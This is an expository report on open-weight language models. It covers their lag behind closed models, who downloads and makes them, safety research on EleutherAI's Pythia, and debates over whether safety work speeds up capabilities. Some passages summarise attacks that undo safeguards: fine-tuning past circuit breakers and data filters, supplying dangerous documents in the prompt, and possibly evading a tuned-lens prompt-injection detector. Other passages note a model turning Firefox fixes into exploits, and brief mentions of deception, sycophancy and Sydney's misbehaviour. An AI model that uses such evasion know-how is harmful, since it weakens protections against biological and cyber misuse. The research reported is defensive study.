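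The evidence shows where EleutherAI's members went, but not whether they would have worked in AI anyway. Even if EleutherAI drew them into the field, the two who joined OpenAI in 2022 would have done little to speed up its work unless they were exceptionally good, because OpenAI was hiring many other researchers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and measured the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better.

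Epoch AI's estimate of the gap depends on what counts as catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the average gap would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release. Its score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so it could well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro on the looser test.

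In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of three months behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and distinguishes public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a current figure by counting the days open models took to match closed models' scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the British government's AI safety institute.

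| Source | Date | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many tests, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2025 or later | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2025 or later | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
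| British institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models try harder to raise their scores on public tests, which makes the models look closer to the frontier than they are. It also warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier is further ahead than these comparisons show.

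Open models that nearly match closed ones on tests aren't always as useful. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap on tests was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 became good enough for many coding tasks only in mid-2026. "Nobody" is surely too strong, because R1 had many users, some of whom were presumably getting something of value. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in June 2025, R1 and another DeepSeek model handled up to 75.6 per cent of the open-model text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models.

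All these estimates mean that open weights mostly spread capabilities. But spreading them can also do harm, especially when the gap is a few months. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who has downloaded the model can run it without an account that Z.ai could suspend. EleutherAI's second premise was reasonable for GPT-3, but that doesn't mean it holds for models like GLM 5.3.

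Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Who makes the leading open models

Companies make most of the open models that people use, and many of those companies are Chinese. Lambert and Brand counted Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Their work grew out of Lambert's campaign for more investment in American open models, and the findings suit his case, but the list of models is public, so others can check it.

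| Region of the maker | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% |

Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new adaptations of the models that Lambert and Brand track were based on Qwen. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters. Ai2's fully open models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, a number Qwen reached in less than three days in February.

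In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) explains why open release suits Chinese companies. Most of them publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. More people then use and adapt the models, which helps the companies improve them and attract more users. If Luong is right, spreading a model can help its maker advance. This works best for a company that can afford to train the next version, since a volunteer group may get the same suggestions from users but lack the compute to act on them.

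American companies are trying to catch up. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* predicted that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026, even if far fewer people used them. In Raschka's December figures, however, Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Volunteers can still refuse to contribute, but they can no longer do much to slow the spread of language models by withholding their own. If EleutherAI had withheld GPT-J in 2021, many people would have had no comparable model to download, whereas in 2026 they would download Qwen instead.

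### What is left for volunteers

Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a small number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which Hugging Face supplied. The 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models in total, made up 0.15 per cent of the models on the site but 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's own 2026 review attributes the same 49.6 per cent to 200 models, apparently because the company mistook the weekly lists for a single list.

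Longpre and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each developer's share of downloads. If four developers have a quarter of downloads each, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, it is 0.52. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Concentration then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups adapted Stable Diffusion, and began to rise again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen.

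Hobbyists and small groups still do a great deal of this work. According to Hugging Face, unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's fell from about 70 to 37 per cent. Many of these developers adapt a company's model to a particular purpose or quantise it, storing each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. They rarely train large models from scratch.

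How important unaffiliated users appear depends on who gets credit for downloads. If a hobbyist uploads a smaller copy of Qwen, a researcher can credit its downloads to the hobbyist or to Alibaba, which developed Qwen. Longpre and colleagues credit whoever uploaded the file. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, they attribute 33.8 per cent of downloads to unaffiliated users and 17.1 per cent to Chinese organisations. Hugging Face puts the share for Chinese models at 41 per cent over roughly the same period. Differences in counting probably explain much of the gap between the two Chinese figures.

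Not all of these people are volunteers in an open research community. The most downloaded source of new models that year was LM Studio Community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a personal computer. AI World notes that LM Studio users need to download each model only once, so this share may understate how much they use the models.

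Volunteers have more room to contribute in fully open research. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Companies that publish only weights leave fully open research to groups such as EleutherAI and Ai2. One of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, was still the eighth most downloaded small language model in May 2026, with 13.4 million downloads. Hugging Face says interest in an open model typically lasts about six weeks, so that number is remarkable for a model from 2022, if it reflects actual use.

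Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests inflate download figures, particularly for small models. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a small version of Meta's OPT whenever its developers test their code. Other programs might do the same with Pythia.

### What the figures can't separate

Another reason downloads are a rough guide to influence is that a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Longpre and colleagues first described the results of *Economies of Open Intelligence* as a shift in "economic power". In a later version, they wrote of "usage share" instead and explained that downloads don't directly measure deployment or revenue.

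The gap between open and closed models can't show whether open releases speed up progress at the frontier. Suppose open releases have no effect on the leading companies, and open models trail by four months. Now suppose instead that competition from free models makes those companies work twice as fast, and open developers keep pace. The gap would still be four months. Test scores would rise faster in the second case, but the scores alone wouldn't show whether the cause was competition, investment or better chips.

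The effects of models, know-how and people are just as hard to separate, because they often arrive together. When Stability AI hired EleutherAI's image researchers, it gained their skills along with methods they had already published. Frontier companies could help settle the question by disclosing when they adopted a published method and whether their own staff were already working on it. As long as they keep these records private, outsiders can show that a company used an open method, but not how much longer the company would have taken without it.

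## Safety research that depends on open models

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that safety researchers needed direct access to a model as large as GPT-3. Much of the research that followed used far smaller models, which were valuable because EleutherAI also published how it had trained them.

### Pythia

EleutherAI built the Pythia models for experiments rather than performance. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained one set of eight on The Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order.

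The team also saved 154 copies, called checkpoints, of each model. One dates from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and the rest from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covered about two million tokens, and a published tool reconstructs exactly which ones.

This design lets researchers change one thing at a time. Pythia models in the same set differ mainly in size, whereas a difference in behavior between two unrelated models could come from their size, data or settings. Researchers can also use the checkpoints to find when a model acquired an ability and what data it had been trained on by then. Among the open families that Biderman and colleagues compared, OPT had only two checkpoints for some of its models and BLOOM had eight. Developers of closed models normally provide access only to the finished version, with no list of its training data.

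Researchers can also rerun part of a model's training with altered text. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 per cent of training for four Pythia models, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four then showed less gender stereotyping in a test about occupations, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to favour the opposite of the stereotypes.

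### Predicting what a model will memorise

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's medical details. Several of Pythia's developers expected models to memorise more of the text used late in training. To test this, they gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether the output matched the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the start of training.

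In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could use a cheap model to predict what an expensive one would memorise. Predictions from the smallest Pythia model were almost always right, since the largest had also memorised 95.6 per cent of the passages that the smallest had. But these shared passages made up only 19.7 per cent of what the largest model had memorised.

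The table converts their results to a case in which the finished 12-billion-parameter model has memorised 1,000 passages. The compute figures are based on the assumption that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Model used for the prediction | Share of the full training cost | Memorised passages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 197 | 9 |
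| 1.4 billion | 12% | 554 | 44 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 795 | 104 |
| 12 billion, early checkpoint | 16% | 500 | 45 |
| 12 billion, late checkpoint | 86% | 916 | 55 |

Missing a passage is worse than raising a false alarm, because the passage could end up in a finished model, while a false alarm only wastes a test that takes little compute. None of the predictions that take little compute is good enough by this standard, and a developer who waits for the late checkpoint has already spent most of the money.

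More recent work suggests that memorisation was hard to predict early in training partly because the test counts a passage as memorised only if all 32 tokens are right. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows individual tokens through Pythia's checkpoints and finds that much of the memorisation happens before step 20,000, about 14 per cent of the way through training. Counting individual tokens therefore allows earlier predictions.

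### The tuned lens

Some safety researchers want to know how a model arrives at its output. A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In 2020 Nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which takes the vector from an earlier layer and converts it directly into a prediction of the next token, as if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, this showed a rough guess that improved from layer to layer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several newer models. With BLOOM and a small version of OPT, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had been given.

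The logit lens was also biased towards certain words. At most layers of a GPT-Neo model, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits, on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By the same measure, the final predictions of the second-smallest and largest Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

One reason is that layers represent information in different ways, so the final conversion misreads the earlier ones. The tuned lens adds a translation step. For a vector h from a given layer, it calculates:

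Ah + b

The lens then applies the final conversion to the result. Training fits the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer and leaves the model unchanged. It fits them to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct answer, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

The tuned lens was much less biased, and its predictions were better on every family of models Belrose and colleagues tried, up to 20 billion parameters. They also checked that the lens relied on features the model itself used. When they removed the features that most affected the lens from the model's internal state, the model's output tended to change disproportionately too.

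The most direct safety application is detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In the team's own tests, the sequence of predictions across layers often revealed such attacks with near-perfect accuracy, but attackers who know about the detector might find ways around it.

### Deep Ignorance

Most safeguards teach a finished model not to use knowledge it already has, and anyone who downloads the model can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tried instead to stop a model from acquiring the knowledge.

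O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms that Meta's Llama 3.3 had extracted from papers on the subject. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90 per cent of them.
2. A small language model, trained on papers labelled by experts and on other examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

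The stronger version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining data. The weaker version did the same for the main data but used both stages for a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Even when the team used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for training.

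The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using Pythia's design and 550 billion tokens for each. One was trained on unfiltered data. By the formula used earlier for GPT-NeoX-20B, each full run took about 40 per cent as much compute as training that model. The team also applied circuit breaking to some models, with both filtered and unfiltered training data. This technique scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous topics.

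The team measured dangerous knowledge with questions on subjects such as virology. The questions were related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model that guessed would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, each answer scored alone | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
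| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they couldn't compare the answers, but on multiple choice it removed only around half of their advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the exam, although the team had removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

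The team then attacked the models by training them on the dangerous biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected only by circuit breaking. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles also quickly weakened circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

### Where the protection failed

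Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents. The team points out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can search thousands of papers and combine their contents.

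A second limit is cost. The team's four training attacks took about 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 chips. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They think getting the text is the main obstacle, because the biology questions and papers they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

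Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the same government institute, tested a case where the missing data is easy to get. They trained models to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, using data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins, but further training on the missing proteins restored their performance for about $80 or less. A filter is therefore weak protection when the missing information is in a public database.

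O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful replies. O'Brien's team tried to go beyond filtering by training models on false information about biology, but this failed and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

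Deep Ignorance is relevant to closed models too. Someone who opposes open releases could object that it mostly solves a problem those releases create, since outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights are private. But weights can be stolen, and users do get around the safeguards on closed models. A closed model that lacks dangerous knowledge has less to reveal when that happens.

### Whether companies filter in the same way

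Companies filter pretraining data, but outsiders can't tell how similar their methods are. OpenAI said it removed "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models using filters it already had, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), so the practice didn't start with Deep Ignorance. Stella Biderman told Fortune that companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything". O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had precisely described what it removed, how much, and how it checked the effect.

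Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as Deep Ignorance. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and a model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its general abilities held up, apart from inconsistent results in mathematics. The researchers left attacks by further training to future work, citing Deep Ignorance, and don't mention whether any Claude model on sale uses the filter.

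Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier companies use basic filtering of training data. Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford. The two researchers tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for companies, although frontier models are far larger than any in the study.

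With filtering, a developer who also wants a version for trusted biologists must train a second model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative, developed with the company AE Studio. During training, knowledge of each dangerous subject goes into its own set of extra neurons, which the developer can delete later. One training run covering four subjects can therefore produce 16 versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, but Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

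### What companies release to outside researchers

Companies also publish interpretability tools. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* introduced a tool that draws a graph of some of the steps a model took to reach an output. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with Decode Research, an outside group. Claude's weights are private, so the tool works on open-weight models from other developers. The graphs are hosted on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, in what is, according to the site, its first collaboration with Anthropic.

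In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a much larger set of tools for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the set, which includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. Training so many would be expensive for a volunteer group. Researchers can download them from Hugging Face or try them on Neuronpedia. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team that made them has made basic research on such tools a lower priority, so outsiders may have to develop the next generation.

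OpenAI's main contribution was the gpt-oss models. Neuronpedia had added the smaller one by November 2025. The site's code is open source and volunteers contribute to it, so an independent project now maintains the site where the public can use tools from several competing companies.

EleutherAI also works on these tools. In August 2025 it wrote a joint post on circuit tracing with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research and the startup Goodfire (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The accompanying releases were mostly additional tools, including code for training new ones. They make circuit tracing easier to use, but they are weaker evidence of a safety benefit than a case where an outsider found a fault and a company fixed it.

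### Open access and granted access

A company can let selected researchers study a model without releasing it. In April 2026 OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, with the filter on biological content turned off. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Testing an open model could not have shown how much GPT-5.5 knew, and releasing GPT-5.5's weights for the tests would have created the risk they were meant to assess.

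The other studies needed different things:

| Study | Open weights | Open training data | Whether a company could have granted access instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation in Pythia | Needed for the checkpoints | Needed | Yes, but it would have to reveal its data |
| Pronoun experiment | Needed | Needed, in order | Only by letting outsiders repeat part of the training |
| Tuned lens | Needed for the internal vectors | A sample of similar text is enough | Yes |
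| Deep Ignorance, filtering | Not needed, since the team trained its own models | Needed | Only by letting outsiders direct full training runs |
| Deep Ignorance, attacks | Needed | Not needed | Yes, if outsiders could retrain the model without restrictions |
| SecureBio's tests | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, and OpenAI did |

The tuned lens is the clearest case where limited help from a company was enough. Meta had published OPT's weights but not the text it used for testing, so a member of the OPT team helped train a lens on that text. Sometimes customer access is enough. EleutherAI first learned that AI21 Labs had trained Jurassic-1 on The Pile by getting the model to repeat passages, which EleutherAI could recognise because The Pile was public.

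The studies that explain where a model's behaviour comes from all needed the training data, not just open weights. A recent example is *Bergson* (2026), which presents a program that traces abilities back to individual training tokens. After a filtered Deep Ignorance model was taught some of the missing biology, the program identified the tokens responsible. Removing those tokens hurt the model's performance 21 times as much as removing tokens at random.

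A company could in principle grant access to everything, including its data and training runs, but it would still decide who gets access, for how long and what they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR. SecureBio had Anthropic's models for a week, while researchers were still making discoveries with Pythia more than three years after its release. They didn't need EleutherAI's permission, and anyone who doubts their results can repeat the tests on the same checkpoints.

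Safety research on open models is limited because the models with published training data are smaller and older than frontier models. A method that works on a model with 7 or 12 billion parameters may not work on a frontier model, and only a company can check. It may be most useful to develop methods on open models and then test them on closed ones, which requires access to both.

Open data can also become hard to get, as The Pile has. The Common Pile can't replace it in these experiments because Pythia wasn't trained on it.

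## How communities and firms separate capabilities work from safety work

A great deal of AI research, including EleutherAI's work on Pythia, can both make AI safer and help companies build better products, so anyone who wants to call a project safety work or capabilities work needs a way to decide. People commonly use four tests:

1. Intent: the project is safety work if its researchers mean to make AI safer.
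2. Topic: it is safety work if it belongs to a field such as alignment or interpretability.
3. Frontier: it is acceptable if it doesn't let anyone do what nobody could do before.
4. Differential effect: it is safety work if it improves safety more than it improves capabilities.

### CarperAI's RLHF library

The tests give different results for trlX, the free RLHF library from CarperAI, a group that grew out of EleutherAI in 2022. For the reinforcement learning step, most developers then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that is difficult to run on large models. The abstract of *trlX* describes software that spreads this work over many GPUs and can handle models of more than 70 billion parameters.

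In its announcement, CarperAI stated a mixed intent to improve both "the performance and safety" of language models. It is also unclear whose intent counts, because Phang and colleagues called CarperAI a lab within EleutherAI, while Humanloop, a company that worked with it, called it a subsidiary of Stability AI. A community worried about AI risk and a company that needs better products could both support the same library.

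Classified by topic, trlX counts as safety work. EleutherAI's *Alignment* page lists code for RLHF among the group's releases, alongside the tuned lens. A company could equally classify the same code as product development.

The library also seems to pass the frontier test. OpenAI had already used RLHF to make InstructGPT, and *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) reports that its models won preference comparisons about as often as the models in the original studies. The library made those earlier results much easier for others to repeat.

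It is unknown whether RLHF improves safety more than capabilities. According to The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*, CarperAI's researchers wrote that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks" and also makes models more useful, but they didn't compare the size of the two effects. Preference comparisons can't show which effect is larger, because people may prefer an answer for being harmless or for being clever.

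| Test | Result for trlX | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Both | CarperAI wanted better performance and more safety |
| Topic | Safety | EleutherAI lists RLHF code under alignment |
| Frontier | Acceptable | It matched results that others already had |
| Differential effect | Unknown | CarperAI reported two benefits but didn't compare them |

A supporter and a critic of trlX can therefore agree on all the facts, even though the supporter cites the topic test and the critic asks for evidence on the differential effect.

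### What the organisations say

In 2021, EleutherAI defended building its models as a means to safety research. It wrote that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger transformer, in which case lessons from current models would still apply. Biderman made a broader argument to a US Senate forum, saying that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back innovation as well as research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models.

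EleutherAI has also distinguished itself from other communities by research topic. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that LAION had released a detector for sexual images and that BigScience had chosen its licence with possible harms in mind. They counted both as safety work but not as technical alignment. EleutherAI ran a reading group on technical alignment with its own curriculum.

By 2026 EleutherAI had divided its work into open-source AI, science and safety. It lists Pythia under open-source AI and studies of models' internal structures under science. Its safety group works on safeguards for open-weight models and on failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). EleutherAI still names interpretability and alignment research as part of its mission, but it now presents open infrastructure as worth building for the whole field. The change makes sense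 because safety researchers no longer depend on EleutherAI for large models.

In 2022, the AI safety startup Conjecture promised to study advanced models without pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept even its alignment research secret by default, so it evidently did not consider work safe to publish just because it was about alignment. By 2024, its founders were campaigning to stop the race to superintelligence.

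Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. It sorted its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and alignment science, which studies whether alignment methods work. It put RLHF in the second category, whose name reflects that the work advances both capabilities and alignment. Anthropic said then that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. It has since become one of the companies developing the most capable models, but it still gives acceleration as a reason for secrecy, as it did when it removed evidence from METR's report in 2026.

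OpenAI has been more doubtful that the two kinds of work can be separated. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that researchers often have to advance safety and capabilities together, but that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities, which is a version of the differential test. Its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, favours safety methods that work better as models become more capable.

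Google DeepMind mainly classifies safety work by the harm it addresses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on the first two. Classifying work by topic in this way does not show whether a particular method also makes models more capable.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) reject the argument that safety research needs frontier models, which is a convenient argument for companies that sell them. They say that researchers can already work on many neglected safety problems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. They also doubt that a company with good motives could reliably stay ahead. Some studies, such as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, need the newest models. But SecureBio only needed access to the model, so the example doesn't show that a safety organisation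 has to build one.

Some advocates of open models reject the assumption that publishing is dangerous. In comments that EleutherAI collected for its retrospective, Nora Belrose complained that too many people in alignment think open models and open results are bad for the world because they will bring AGI sooner or help "the wrong hands". She strongly disagreed and praised EleutherAI as by far the most transparent organisation in the field. She had also benefited from its openness herself, having done research there that she couldn't have done without its compute and volunteers. She didn't explain in the comment why she thought the risks were smaller.

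### Christiano's defence of RLHF

The most detailed argument about whether a safety project sped up AI concerns RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it is too late to stop it. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails.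 More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same components.

Critics argue that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which attracted money and brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano had several answers:

- Developers could get nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later.
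- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be small.
- Making AI less useful would only delay progress. People would underestimate it for longer, then invest more suddenly when they realised their mistake.
- Most of the valuable safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so slower progress now gains less than it seems to.

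Christiano also warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to justify each project by explaining which important failure it would help fix. This amounts to rejecting the topic test, even though RLHF, his own subject, would pass it.

### The replies about ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable, because only one other laboratory, Anthropic, had set it up in the year and a half he counted between the two releases, and Anthropic had many of the same people. The gap was actually two and a half years, which helps his argument.

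Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He thought a version that imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models gives a partial check on how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement in the newer model. But readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. They added that some people use "RLHF" for both methods, since both rely on human ratings. Under that broader definition, the comparison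 is little evidence of what RLHF as a whole contributed.

A later reply cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence for the other side. Sydney behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable", and it seemed to use the best available alternative to RLHF, which would suggest that imitation wasn't an adequate substitute. However, the commenter was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

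Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted an increase of that size. He estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Cancelling ChatGPT's release might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

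Habryka thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's figure of one or two weeks by three to five would give 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, a possibility that this kind of average can hide.

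In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. That would bring powerful AI closer by a few days, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, but not among the top ten. He made clear that all these numbers are guesses, but readers can use them to see which assumptions matter.

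Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal even if someone else would have done it eventually. The same reasoning applies to EleutherAI's argument that other groups would have built a model like GPT-3. The more certain that is, the less blame EleutherAI deserves for the harm, but also the less credit for the safety research.

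### Whether to publish interpretability results

In spring 2023 researchers had a similar argument about interpretability. Understanding a model might reveal deception, but it might also suggest how to build more capable models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, supported the research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), but wanted researchers to keep their results private if they learned enough to advance AI capabilities significantly.

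Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a less strict approach in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They thought the decision to publish should depend on how much a result would help alignment compared with capabilities. Researchers would publish most work widely but first show the riskiest results to a few trusted people. Applying the differential test to each paper is fairer than setting a rule for the whole field, but someone must predict how others will use a finding.

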